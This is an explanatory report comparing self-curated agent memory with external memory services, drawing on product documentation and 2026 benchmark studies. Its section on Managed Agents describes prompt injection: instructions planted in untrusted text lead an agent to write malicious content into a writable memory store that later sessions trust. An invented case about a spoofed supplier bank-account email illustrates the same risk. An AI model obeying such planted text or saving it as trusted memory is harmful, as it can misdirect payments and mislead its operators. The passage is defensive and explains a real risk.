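# Who should curate an AI agent's memory: the agent's own notes or external infrastructure

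## What an agent's memory is and what curating it involves

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a mailbox, to carry out tasks with many steps. The model chooses an action, the software performs it and returns the result, and the loop continues until the task ends. Most people who deploy agents want some of that work to carry over to later sessions. An agent that spent an hour on Monday finding out why a program crashes should not have to repeat that work on Tuesday. The model cannot do this by itself, so some text has to be saved when a session ends. The memory's curator is whoever or whatever chooses that text, which can be the agent, other software, a user, or the operator (the company or person that deploys the agent and sets its rules).

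### Why a model needs stored text

Training stores many facts in a model's weights, the numerical values that determine its output. This is usually called parametric memory. Anthropic's *parametric memory and context*, a teaching page from the developer of the Claude models, describes it as a side effect of learning to predict text. The weights ordinarily stay the same while an agent works, so anything new, such as what a user said this morning, has to reach the model as text along with the request.

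An agent's memory also has to reach the model with every request. OpenAI's developer guide describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", meaning that the model retains nothing from the request before. A chat feels continuous because the application resends the earlier messages with each new one, or because the provider's servers store them and add them back. OpenAI's example is a knock-knock joke, which works only if the application sends the opening lines along with the latest one. By default, a new session starts without anything from earlier ones. *Repository memory*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, says that "a session's knowledge dies with the session unless a file keeps it."

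Researchers are also developing ways to write new information into the weights themselves. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, rates that approach weakest on auditing and deletion, and rates text and database memories strongest on permissions, deletion logs and tracing where an entry came from. A person can open a file, read an entry and delete it, which nobody can do with a weight, so the question of who should curate mostly concerns stored text.

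### Context window, raw record and memory store

AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview from an industry foundation for agent software, defines memory as any information that persists beyond a single call to the model. This includes chat history, saved notes and half-finished workflows, and the arguments about curation depend on distinguishing between them.

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, including the answer it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory and gives a limit of 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for most of the company's current models. The operator's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, every message and every tool result take up room in the window. Choosing what goes in it still matters when the window is large, because accuracy and recall fall as it fills, which Anthropic calls context rot.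 AAIF adds that if a user states a preference and later reverses it, a long transcript holds both versions, and the model or the application still has to work out which one applies.

When a long task nearly fills the context window, software can replace the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. Compaction determines what the model sees at the next step of the same task, whereas durable memory determines what remains available after the session ends. AAIF argues that the two need different policies, since a detail the next step doesn't need may matter a month later.

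The raw record is the unedited log of what people and software said and did. One example is the "session" in Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* defines a session as an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, from which an operator can reconstruct a whole run. Software can add lines to the log but cannot alter earlier ones. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the log is kept outside the context window because summarizing and trimming force irreversible choices about what to keep, and it is hard to know in advance which details later steps will need. With the log intact, the agent's software can retrieve any part of it.

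The memory store consists of the files or database that outlast a session and that later sessions read. Its entries are usually selective and reworded, which makes them short enough to use but also fallible. The model sees a saved entry only if the application finds it and copies it into the context window. Anthropic's article *The components of agent memory*, published on 6 November 2026, similarly separates session logs, memory notes, organised knowledge such as a wiki, and injected context, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*. The logs are the raw record, the notes and the wiki make up the store, and the injected context is the part of the store that reaches the window.

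A checkpoint saves the state of an unfinished run, such as a pending approval or a retry count, so that the run can resume after a crash. It looks like memory, but it serves a different purpose and is no longer needed once the run ends.

### The curating functions

Surveys divide curation in slightly different ways. Han and colleagues describe a life cycle of construction, management, retrieval, consolidation and forgetting, and governance. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports a coarser academic scheme of formation, management and retrieval, in which "management" includes resolving conflicts, selective forgetting and updating knowledge. That category is too broad for deciding who should be in charge, because an operator might let an agent merge duplicate notes but never let it erase a customer's file. A list of six functions is more useful.

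Admitting an entry means deciding whether to store an observation and how to word it. This is difficult because the model has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next, as Anthropic says in introducing its November article. AAIF counts stable preferences, approved conventions and verified facts among the good candidates, and speculative conclusions, passwords and untrusted content among the poor ones. Even harmless material can be recorded too broadly. If a user picks the programming language Python for one prototype, an entry could easily make that look like a lasting preference.

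Consolidation turns several experiences or entries into something shorter or more general. The term comes from the study of human memory. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) contrasts consolidation, which extracts recurring patterns, drops incidental detail and connects new information to old, with preserving every episode as a raw record. AI Engineer's *Agent Memory*, a guide from a conference series for software engineers, distinguishes three operations called consolidation: removing duplicates, merging compatible statements and inferring a broader lesson. The first two should not change the meaning, but the third creates a new claim that needs its own support. For example, someone's request for bullet points in one report doesn't show that they want them everywhere.

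Two entries will eventually disagree, and how the curator should resolve the conflict depends on its cause. If the agent misread its source, the curator should correct the entry. If the world has changed, the curator should mark the old entry as replaced by the new one, but need not erase it. If one entry records a one-off exception to the other, the curator should narrow the scope of the general entry. If two sources simply contradict each other, AI Engineer recommends keeping both entries and noting who claims what. Always trusting the newest or most confident entry would treat all these cases the same way.

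Curating also involves deciding which entries to keep and which to delete. A store can stop using an entry by ranking it lower in searches, treating it as expired, barring it from certain uses, or purging it, which means erasing it so that no one can retrieve it. These methods are easy to confuse, and purging is harder than it looks. AAIF notes that information can survive in summaries, profiles and caches after the original conversation has gone. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) observes that wrongly keeping an entry may preserve outdated or sensitive information, while deleting it too early may remove context that the agent needs. It recommends making both operations auditable and reversible "where possible". The qualification matters for purges, because an operator can easily reverse one only if the information still exists somewhere.

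Recording provenance means noting where each entry came from, who or what wrote it, and when. A fuller record includes lineage, the chain of sources and earlier entries behind the entry. AI Engineer gives the example of Mira, who tells a project assistant that her colleague Leon prefers email. Mira is the speaker, Leon is the subject and the assistant is the recorder. If the entry doesn't keep those roles distinct, Mira's secondhand information about Leon can be mistaken for her own preference. Provenance does not make an entry true, but without it a curator has little basis for checking or correcting one.

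Retrieval selects which entries enter the context window for the current task. It is part of curation because an accurate entry has no effect if the agent never reads it. AI Engineer separates eligibility from ranking. Eligibility is whether the agent may use an entry, which depends on whether the entry is current, concerns the right person, and is accessible to this user. For example, the agent should exclude another customer's preference, however closely its wording matches the query. Ranking then orders the eligible entries.

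### Three arrangements

Han and colleagues ask who decides what should be stored, and with how much confidence. Anyone designing a memory system has to answer this question. There are broadly three answers, and they apply to the other functions as well as to admission.

The agent can curate its memory alone, using tools to create, edit and delete entries as it sees fit, without any review. Such entries are self-authored notes. Because the agent has the task in front of it, it may be best placed to judge which details mattered. The risk is that an agent that misunderstood something will record the misunderstanding in its notes, then read it as established fact in later sessions.

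Outside software or people can curate the memory instead, while the agent only reads it. A memory service, for instance, is separate software that extracts facts from conversations, compares them with what it already holds and updates its database. The maintainers of a software project also curate memory when they write a file of standing instructions for coding agents. Outside curation is beyond the working agent's control, but it can still introduce model errors, because many memory services use a language model to extract facts.

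The agent can also propose changes to its memory while something outside it checks them, logs them or enforces rules on them. A write gate is a check that a proposed memory must pass before it is stored. AI Engineer argues that only a control at the point of storage can enforce a ban on saving sensitive content, because a prompt asking the model not to save it is just a request. A gate can stop a bad entry, whereas a log only lets someone find and undo it afterwards. Anthropic's "dreaming" feature, which reorganises an agent's memory between sessions, allows either approach. Techzine's *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents* reports that developers can apply its changes automatically or review them first, and The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* adds that the process builds a new store and leaves the original intact.

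An operator can split control of an agent's memory by function. In a coding example from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, the agent decides what to write in a block for important facts, but the software caps that block at 1,100 tokens. Another operator might let the agent add and merge entries freely, have software stamp each one with its source and date, and allow only a person to purge entries. Control can also be split by the kind of entry. AAIF separates source material, memory and instruction. A web page is a source, and a note about the page may become a memory, but neither should gain the authority of an approved instruction merely because it remains in storage.

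### An invented case

The following case is invented. The owner of a small company uses an AI agent as an office assistant. It reads the company's mail, prepares payments and keeps a memory store from one session to the next. Three things reach that memory in the course of a spring:

- On 3 March the owner lays down a rule: no payment over 5,000 euros goes out without her approval.
- On 10 April an email arrives saying that a supplier's bank account has changed.
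- On 2 June a former client asks the company to delete his data.

All three are short pieces of text that a poorly designed store would save as similar notes, but they need quite different handling. The rule is an instruction from someone entitled to give it, and it is useful only if every rewrite preserves both the amount and the need for approval. It also has to be applied to each new payment. In AI Engineer's terms, a remembered permission is historical information, so a record that the owner approved a transfer in March does not authorise anything today.

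The email is only a claim, and it conflicts with the account number the company has been using. It is more recent, but that doesn't show that the supplier sent it. The client's request is different because he is asking for his details to be removed from memory. They may be in entries about him, summaries that mention him among others, a search index and the raw record, and deleting one copy leaves the rest.

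Each curating function raises two questions: what goes wrong if the agent is the only curator, and what are the drawbacks of outside enforcement? Something has gone wrong when the state of the memory leads a later session to do something the owner would not have allowed, or to fail at something it could have done. The drawbacks include expense, delay, the time people spend reviewing entries, and the loss of useful memories that a strict check rejects. If a memory service would have made the same mistake as the agent, that mistake is not a reason to give the service the function.

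## Notes the agent writes for itself

The simplest way to give an agent a lasting memory is to let it keep files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses two kinds. People write the CLAUDE.md files, and Claude writes a second set called auto memory. Claude reads both as text when a session starts. Anthropic describes both as "context, not enforced configuration", so Claude usually follows them but can fail to.

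### From a correction to a saved note

A CLAUDE.md file holds standing instructions for a project, such as build commands and naming conventions. Teams can share one along with their code, and a company can install one on every developer's machine. Anthropic suggests adding a line when Claude makes the same mistake twice, or when a user repeats a correction from the last session. One command has Claude draft a CLAUDE.md from the existing code. Another has it search the instructions for outdated or contradictory lines and propose edits, which it makes only if the user asks.

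Auto memory has no such approval step. As Claude works, it judges whether a piece of information would be useful in a future conversation, and in some sessions it saves nothing. It writes four kinds of note:

- facts about the user, such as their role and working preferences
- feedback, meaning corrections the user made and approaches they confirmed
- project matters that the code doesn't show, such as deadlines and decisions
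- pointers to outside information, such as the address of a bug tracker

Claude is supposed to leave out of its notes anything it could work out from the code or that CLAUDE.md already covers. A user can also ask Claude to remember something, such as that the tests need a certain database running, and Claude saves it to auto memory. To put it in CLAUDE.md, the user has to ask Claude to add it there or edit the file themselves. Someone who states a rule in chat could easily think they have added it to the team's instructions when it has gone into Claude's own notes.

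Claude Code keeps those notes on the user's computer, in one folder per project, and doesn't copy them to other machines or cloud sessions. Each folder contains an index file, MEMORY.md, and a separate file for each memory. At the start of the next session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever limit comes first. It doesn't load the individual files, which Claude opens later with its ordinary file tools if it decides it needs them. A saved fact can therefore fail to reach the model if its line in the index falls outside the loaded part or if Claude never opens its file.

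When the index nears its size limit, Claude Code prompts Claude to shorten it by moving detail into the other files and by merging or dropping stale entries. If Claude goes over the limit, the write still succeeds, but the software returns an error with an instruction to rewrite the index. Claude chooses what to cut, and the line count doesn't show which entries are trivial and which the user would badly miss.

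These notes are plain text that users can read, edit or delete, and the interface displays a message such as "Saved 2 memories" when Claude writes some. Auto memory is on by default in sessions on the user's own machine. The notes stay until the user or Claude removes them, but Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period. A note can therefore remain after the transcript of its original conversation is gone, and then nobody can check the note against it.

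Anthropic recommends other mechanisms for rules that have to hold. Permission settings apply whatever Claude decides. A hook is a command that the software runs at a fixed point, and a hook that runs before a tool call can block the call. If the owner's rule about payments over 5,000 euros were in either kind of memory file, it would remind the office assistant to ask. A hook could check the amount of each payment and block the large ones until the owner approves, even if the assistant had lost the note.

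### Notes written after the work is over

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produces its memories later and in a different way. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Memories* described them as off by default. They were unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland at launch. OpenAI extended them to those places the same month, also off by default, according to changelog text in *Now in Europe*, a post on its developer forum.

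Once a user enables memories, Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for some time, so that it doesn't summarize unfinished work, and it skips very short sessions. A background process then extracts memories from each conversation, and a further step consolidates them across conversations. The user can choose a different model for each step. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Memories* (2026), the resulting files include recaps of individual conversations, a searchable registry of insights and a short summary. Codex adds the summary, which has a budget of about 5,000 tokens, to the prompt of later sessions.

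Codex is a borderline case of self-authored notes because its curator belongs to the same product as the working agent but runs after the conversation and may be a different model. The curator can see how the conversation ended, which an agent writing a note halfway through can't, but it has to infer from the transcript which details mattered to the work.

OpenAI calls Codex's memory files "generated state", which users can inspect but shouldn't rely on editing by hand. Users control memory mainly through settings. They can stop a particular conversation from using memories or from contributing to them. They can also exclude every conversation in which Codex searched the web or called certain outside tools. This setting excludes conversations based on where their text came from, so nobody has to judge whether a given web page is hostile. But a single web search then keeps everything else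 the user said in that conversation out of memory. OpenAI tells teams to keep rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md, a file of written instructions like CLAUDE.md, or in the project's documentation.

Newer OpenAI features draw on material the user never typed to an agent. Computer History, which MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* covered in August 2026, converts a person's actions on a Mac into memory files for ChatGPT and Codex. It is also off by default. The more such a feature records, the less users can check what the agent knows by recalling what they told it.

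### Files the agent edits and the platform tracks

Anthropic's Managed Agents service combines the agent's own notes with outside controls. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* defines the service's memory store as a collection of text documents, which appears as a folder in the agent's isolated environment. The agent reads and edits the documents with the same tools it uses for any other file, without needing permission for each edit. The feature is still in beta.

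The platform saves an immutable version every time a memory changes and records which session made the change. An operator can look up an old version and copy its text back, but there is no single command to restore it. The platform keeps versions for 30 days, or longer if they are among the recent versions of a memory still in use. Deleting a memory leaves its old versions in place, so an operator who needs to remove a person's details has to redact the old versions separately.

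Access restrictions can prevent bad edits. An operator can attach a store as read-only, so that the file system rejects any attempt to write to it. A session can have up to eight stores with different permissions. The office assistant's owner could put verified bank details in a read-only store and give the agent a second store for its working notes. The April email might then lead the agent to note a claimed change of account, but the agent couldn't alter the verified number. It could still pay the wrong account if it trusted its note over the verified store, so payments would need a separate check.

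Operators have to choose this protection, because stores attach with write access by default. A June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warned about that default. An attacker can use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in untrusted text the agent handles, to get the agent to write malicious content into the store. Later sessions would read that content as trusted memory, and version tracking would record the malicious edit like any other change by an authorized session.

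### Reorganizing the store between sessions

An agent that adds occasional notes doesn't maintain the whole collection. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes how a memory store accumulates duplicates, contradictions and stale entries over many sessions. Dreaming is a separate job that cleans up the store. Anthropic announced dreaming at a developer conference in May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and still labels it a research preview.

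A dream takes one existing store and 1 to 100 transcripts of past sessions. It first copies the store. A model that the operator selects then reads the transcripts, merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value and adds new insights. This takes minutes to a few hours, and the operator pays for the tokens. Access to the transcripts is an advantage over rewriting notes from the notes alone, because the model can compare an entry with what people said, though only in the sessions that the operator included.

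According to Anthropic's documentation, operators can review the new store before any agent uses it, then attach it to future sessions or delete it. They can also watch the job and read its transcript afterwards. But a store with thousands of entries takes a long time to read, so many operators will be tempted to use the automatic updates that Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes as the alternative.

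The operator has fairly loose control over the contents. They can ask for a dream to focus on coding preferences, for example, or to keep certain material unchanged. According to Anthropic, requests to change a particular sentence generally have no effect, so the operator has to make such edits in the new store. Replacing a contradicted entry with the latest value is also risky for the office assistant, because the latest value for the supplier's bank account is the one in the unverified email. Each dream also means that a model rewrites the notes again, and repeated rewriting can make them worse.

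Evidence that dreaming helps comes mainly from Anthropic's customers. Harvey, which uses Managed Agents for legal drafting, had its agents remember workarounds for awkward file types and quirks of particular tools, and completion rates rose about sixfold in its own tests. The announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 1 percent to about 6 percent, or from 10 percent to about 60 percent.

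### Why let the agent decide

One argument for self-curation is that the agent knows the task. Suppose it tries nine fixes for a crash and the tenth works because of an odd setting on one server. The agent has just seen the failures and knows which detail mattered, so it can write a two-line note that saves an hour next time. A general rule for extracting facts might record the user's name and the programming language but miss the setting. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives a similar example from Netflix, whose agents carry over insights that took several turns to reach and corrections a person made partway through.

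This is a good argument for letting the agent propose what to save. It is a weaker argument about what to delete, because the agent knows its present task much better than the later tasks that will depend on the store. It also has little bearing on authority, since an agent that understands the supplier's invoice perfectly still can't tell from an email alone whether the supplier's bank account has changed.

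Anthropic says it has found that agents use memory best when it builds on tools they already know, such as the command line and ordinary file operations. This is plausible, since coding agents spend much of their time reading and editing files and can use the same skills on a folder of notes. Anthropic also says that with file-based memory, its latest models save better-organized notes and are more discerning about what to remember. Its announcement cites internal benchmarks but includes no comparison with a dedicated memory service.

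Customer reports in the same announcement are more specific. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, credits memory with 97 percent fewer first-pass errors at 27 percent lower cost, and Wisedocs says its document verification went 30 percent faster with memory. These figures suggest that memory helps a lot with repetitive work, but they don't show that the agent should curate it, because an external memory service might have produced the same gains.

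The third argument is that the agent doesn't need a schema, a list of fields fixed in advance. A database designed for customer preferences has no obvious place for "this client's scanned forms are always upside down", but the agent can write that in a text file. This flexibility is valuable because operators often can't predict what an agent will learn. However, free text is harder to check from outside. Software can easily verify that a field called "approval limit" still contains 5,000, but not that a rewritten paragraph still imposes the same limit. As a compromise, Claude Code adds a few structured labels to free text, including the kind of note and the time of the last change.

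### A test of models managing their own context

*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) tests self-curation in an experiment, but the model curates its context window during a task rather than notes that last between sessions. The idea goes back at least to MemGPT (2023), in which the model moves text between its context window and outside storage. The 2026 study uses NVIDIA's open-source harness, NOOA, which is the software that runs the loop around the model.

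The study compares two ways of compacting a long history. In the harness-driven runs, the software compacts the history when it fills 80 percent of the allowed context. A model summarizes the older part, while the initial instructions and the ten most recent events are kept word for word. In the model-driven runs, the working model chooses when to compact and which events to replace, and writes the summary itself. It can see how full the context is, gets a warning near the limit, and is instructed to consider compacting only once usage reaches 85 percent. The harness archives the original events, and the model can retrieve any of them by tag.

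The researchers varied the context limit from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, using small limits to imitate much longer tasks. They ran four models on two benchmarks. OfficeQA Pro v2 has 90 questions about US federal receipts and expenditures, which an agent answers by searching a large set of documents. MLE-bench Lite has 22 machine learning competitions.

GPT-6.1 Sol benefited most from managing its own context. On the document questions with 32,000 tokens of context, it scored 56 percent, compared with 21 percent when the harness managed the context. At the same budget, Kimi K3 scored only slightly higher, 43 percent compared with 41, but processed 41 percent fewer input tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved less, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than with the harness until the budget was large enough that the two methods scored about the same. The gains shrank as the budget grew, and on the machine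 learning competitions they were small and appeared only at the tightest budgets.

The models also used the control differently. GPT, Kimi and DeepSeek compacted in 42 to 53 percent of tasks, while Opus did so in only 4 percent. The table gives the typical reduction in request size after a compaction, the share of compactions whose archived material the model later reopened, and how each model tended to respond to its first warning under a 64,000-token budget.

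| Model | Median reduction | Compactions later reopened | Response to the first warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.7 times smaller | 19% | Read the tool's documentation before compacting in 69% of cases |
| Kimi K3 | 2.1 times smaller | 7% | Compacted straight away in 49% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.8 times smaller | 3% | Inspected the history first in 46% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.5 times smaller | 14%, from few compactions | Gave an answer in most cases |

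The timing of compaction depended heavily on the prompt. When told to wait until they had used 85 percent of the budget, most models came close. Without that instruction, Kimi's median first compaction fell from about 84 percent of a 128,000-token budget to 29 percent, and DeepSeek's fell from 83 percent of a 256,000-token budget to 40 percent. Opus, which had hardly compacted at all, began compacting regularly, at a median of 16 percent of a 128,000-token budget. The paper calls this premature compaction "context anxiety". It hurt Kimi and DeepSeek, which scored about 8 points below the harness at budgets of 128,000 tokens and above. GPT and Opus showed no comparable change.

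Opus's behaviour changed completely with one line of instruction, which suggests that its low use of the tool wasn't simply inability, so models can't be sorted simply into those that can curate and those that can't. Devoto and colleagues conjecture that GPT may have had relevant training, and they point to Codex, which now offers an experimental mode with similar abilities. *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, a September 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, describes the mode, which is off by default, as combining saved notes, retrievable history and a tool for starting a fresh context window. However, the researchers don't know how any of the four models was trained. With 90 questions and 22 competitions, some of the smaller differences could also be chance.

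Better judgement may not explain all of GPT's gain. The harness always kept the last ten events, which is a poor rule when several of them are long documents and the context is small. A better rule might have closed part of the gap. The paper also lists the tool for retrieving archived events only as a feature of the model-driven runs, so part of GPT's gain may have come from being able to look up those events again.

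The archive is important for durable memory too. After nearly one in five of its compactions, GPT retrieved something it had removed, and the researchers describe that share as a lower bound. They take this as a sign that GPT is comfortable with the tool. But GPT, the most successful curator in the study, was also regularly removing material that turned out to be useful, and it could recover that material only because the harness had kept the originals. DeepSeek's rate of 3 percent might reflect better choices or a failure to notice what was missing, and neither the scores nor the reopening rates can show which.

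An agent writing durable notes has a harder job, since it may not find out for weeks that it saved the wrong details. Searching the raw history would help, as it did here, if the operator has kept it and the agent realizes something is missing.

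## Separate memory services and what they cost

With a memory service, the working agent no longer has to decide what to save. Two well-known services are Mem0, which stores short facts, and Zep, which stores a graph of dated facts.

### From a message to an answer

Mem0 processes a conversation in pairs of messages, usually one from the user and the assistant's reply. Its developers, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe these steps:

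1. A language model reads the new pair, along with the ten messages before it and a summary of the whole conversation. It then writes down any facts worth keeping, such as that the user is vegetarian and avoids dairy.
2. Software converts each new fact into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses it to find the ten most similar facts in the database.
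3. The model compares the new fact with those ten and either adds it, updates an existing entry, deletes an entry that the fact contradicts, or changes nothing.
4. When a question arrives, software finds the stored facts closest to it in meaning and puts them in the agent's prompt.

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the Zep service as a temporal knowledge graph. A knowledge graph is a network whose points represent things such as people and companies, and whose links represent facts about them. According to *ElephantBroker* (2026), which describes a similar system, Zep's graph has three layers: the raw messages, the entities and facts extracted from them, and summaries of groups of related entities. Each fact has four times: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when Zep recorded it and when Zep retired it. If a supplier changed banks on 1 April and the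 company heard about it on 10 April, Zep can store both dates. According to Zep's *What Is a Temporal Knowledge Graph?*, the service keeps replaced facts and marks them as invalid, whereas Mem0 can delete them in step 3.

To answer a question, Zep searches by meaning, by keyword and by following links through the graph, then merges and reranks the results, as Zhou, Li and colleagues explain in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026).

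In both services, a language model writes the entries, and it can misread a message just as the agent can. Chhikara and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract facts and choose what to do with them. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026), which describes a competing system, reports that Zep makes several model calls for each message to identify people and things, match them to existing entries, extract facts, work out dates and invalidate old facts.

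The advantage of a memory service is that it processes every message the application sends, even when an agent in the middle of a long task might save nothing itself. The agent also can't make the service skip a message or reword the result.

External storage can also work without a model. BM25, a long-established search method, indexes the raw messages and ranks them by how well their words match the question. The operator doesn't have to decide in advance what to keep, so BM25 is a useful baseline for judging what extraction adds.

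### A test against the unedited conversation

Peng (2026), in *MemoryTax*, tested whether services still help when a model is strong enough to search for itself. The test used one conversation from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations between two people. It has 419 turns over 19 sessions, and 152 questions about them. Peng ran seven methods with three models each:

- Full context puts the whole conversation in the prompt with every question.
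- BM25 supplies the eight best-matching turns, plus the two turns on either side of each.
- Mem0 supplies up to 200 extracted facts.
- Zep supplies up to 20 facts from its graph.
- Three coding agents, Pi, Codex and Claude Code, get the conversation as a file and search it with their own tools, starting afresh for each question.

In each run, one model did all the work, including writing the Mem0 or Zep store. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the list price of the whole run with Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the models. The prices for BM25, Mem0 and Zep are Peng's building cost plus 152 times his cost per question.

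| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 | Cost with Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 74% | 92% | 95% | $17.84 |
| BM25 | 74% | 82% | 90% | about $2 |
| Mem0 | 78% | 80% | 95% | about $37 |
| Zep | 43% | 51% | 87% | about $7.40 |
| Pi | 63% | 91% | 99% | $6.95 |
| Codex | 28% | 88% | 98% | $25.41 |
| Claude Code | 29% | 91% | 97% | $28.41 |

Mem0 did best with the weakest model, GPT-4o-mini. The coding agents did badly with that model, partly because it often didn't search. Claude Code almost never opened the conversation file, and Codex didn't open it for about a quarter of the questions. With GPT-6 Luna, Mem0 scored 12 points below full context. With Opus, it matched full context but cost about twice as much.

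Chhikara and colleagues report that Mem0 uses over 90 percent fewer tokens than supplying the full context. However, they count only the text supplied when the agent answers a question, not the text that models process while building the memory store. Mem0 therefore saves tokens overall only if the agent answers enough questions for the savings to exceed the tokens used to build the store.

With GPT-4o-mini, Peng's Mem0 store cost $0.559 to build and $0.0013 per question. Full context cost nothing to prepare and $0.0028 per question, so Mem0 saved $0.0015 on each question. Peng puts the break-even point at 372 questions for GPT-4o-mini, 545 for GPT-6 Luna and 596 for Opus. The test had 152 questions, after which Mem0 with GPT-4o-mini had cost about $0.76, compared with $0.43 for full context.

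Those break-even points favor Mem0 because they compare it with rereading the whole conversation for every question, which is wasteful. With Opus, a question cost $0.074 through Mem0 but only $0.046 through Pi, so at those prices Mem0 would never become cheaper than Pi. Zep would become cheaper than Pi after about 160 questions, though with lower accuracy. BM25 was cheaper and more accurate than Zep with all three models.

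### Writers and readers

Peng also had each model answer from the stores the other models had written. In this table, each row is a store and each column is the model that answered from it.

| Store | Read by GPT-4o-mini | Read by GPT-6 Luna | Read by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, written by GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 83% | 84% |
| Mem0, written by GPT-6 Luna | 74% | 80% | 81% |
| Mem0, written by Opus 5.5 | 89% | 91% | 95% |
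| Zep, written by GPT-4o-mini | 43% | 43% | 45% |
| Zep, written by GPT-6 Luna | 52% | 51% | 55% |
| Zep, written by Opus 5.5 | 66% | 71% | 87% |

The model that wrote the memory mattered more than the model that read it. GPT-4o-mini scored 89 percent when reading the Mem0 store that Opus wrote, while Opus scored 84 percent when reading the one that GPT-4o-mini wrote. In Zep, Opus scored only 2 points higher than GPT-4o-mini when both read the graph that GPT-4o-mini wrote. A newer model isn't necessarily a better writer, since every reader did slightly worse with GPT-6 Luna's Mem0 store than with GPT-4o-mini's.

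Peng concludes that a stronger reader doesn't recover what a weaker writer left out. But all three readers got the same retrieved facts from a given store and couldn't search it again, so a fact they lacked might have been stored but not retrieved.

In *MemForest*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in tests of seven memory systems. From a sample of 200 questions, they examined the wrong answers for which the model hadn't received the evidence it needed. Mem0 produced 83 of these errors, and in 49 of them the evidence wasn't in the store. Zep produced 25, and the evidence was in the store every time. Peng's explanation therefore fits Mem0 well, but Zep's low scores may have more to do with retrieval.

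### How far the result reaches

Peng's test covers only one conversation, with one run for each combination of method and model, so a gap of a few questions could be chance. Mem0's lead over full context with GPT-4o-mini is about six answers. GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers, using a lenient standard, and the answer key contains at least one mistake, which accounts for the only question that Pi with Opus got "wrong".

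The coding agents also had more information, because only they could read the captions of the photos included in some turns. The evidence for 64 of the 152 questions was in those turns. On the other 88, Pi with Opus scored 100 percent, and full context, Mem0, Codex and Claude Code each scored 99 percent. So with the strongest model, Mem0 was about as accurate as the other methods, and its drawback was cost.

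The services might do better with other settings. Peng used the defaults, which gave the model ten times as many facts from Mem0 as from Zep. Chen and colleagues limited every system they compared with their own to ten pieces of evidence. Under that limit, Zep scored 71 percent and Mem0 scored 50 percent on LongMemEval-S, another test of long conversations. Neither result gives an operator a good basis for choosing between the two services.

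Peng left out LoCoMo's unanswerable questions, as the Mem0 researchers had done, so an agent would have lost no points for inventing information missing from its memory, such as an office assistant making up an account number.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns long histories. Full context used about 29,000 tokens per question, which fits easily in a current model's context window, but years of company mail would not. Accuracy can also fall when the text does fit. When Zhou and colleagues moved from short to medium-length inputs on one benchmark, accuracy with the full text in the prompt fell from 43 to 19 percent, while SimpleMem, a system that stores condensed entries, stayed at about 35 percent.

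Searching the raw record might work better than rereading it when histories are long. *Agent Memory: Characterization and System Implications of Stateful Long-Horizon Workloads*, a Stanford-led study by Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026), compared memory systems on five histories of about 360,000 tokens each, with 300 questions in total. Using Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, BM25 keyword search answered 47 percent correctly and Mem0 answered 32 percent. BM25 finished in 16 minutes, while Mem0 took four hours. This supports Peng's result at more than ten times the length, although Peng tested an agent that does its own searching rather than keyword search. Omri and colleagues note that BM25 does less well when a question uses different words from the source or needs several facts combined.

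### Where the building effort goes

Most of the time needed to build a memory store goes to work done after facts are extracted. Chen and colleagues fed one LoCoMo conversation of about 20,000 tokens to several systems, all using the same model on one graphics processor. EverMemOS took 15 minutes to build its store, Mem0 19, MemoryOS 46 and Zep 53. Maintenance, such as comparing new facts with stored ones and updating the store, accounted for 91 percent of model-call time in Mem0 and 94 percent in MemoryOS.

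Adding hardware barely speeds up the builds. The updates have to run in sequence because each one depends on entries that the previous one may have changed. When the researchers replayed the model calls as though they had unlimited capacity, the builds became at most 1.6 times faster.

MemoryOS also has a model rewrite a user's whole profile as new evidence arrives. More than three quarters of the output repeated what the profile already contained, so the operator was mostly paying for copied text. Despite this copying, the final profile, which was limited to 2,000 tokens, was missing 87 percent of the facts that had ever entered it.

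Chen and colleagues built MemForest to avoid this. It stores extracted facts permanently but can regenerate its summaries. The facts sit in date order at the bottom of a tree, and each summary above them covers a small group of facts or lower summaries. When a new fact arrives, a model rewrites only the summaries on the path from that fact to the top of the tree. MemForest processed the same conversation in 105 seconds. On LoCoMo, it matched the accuracy of EverMemOS, the strongest of the six systems it was compared with, when both used the same Qwen model.

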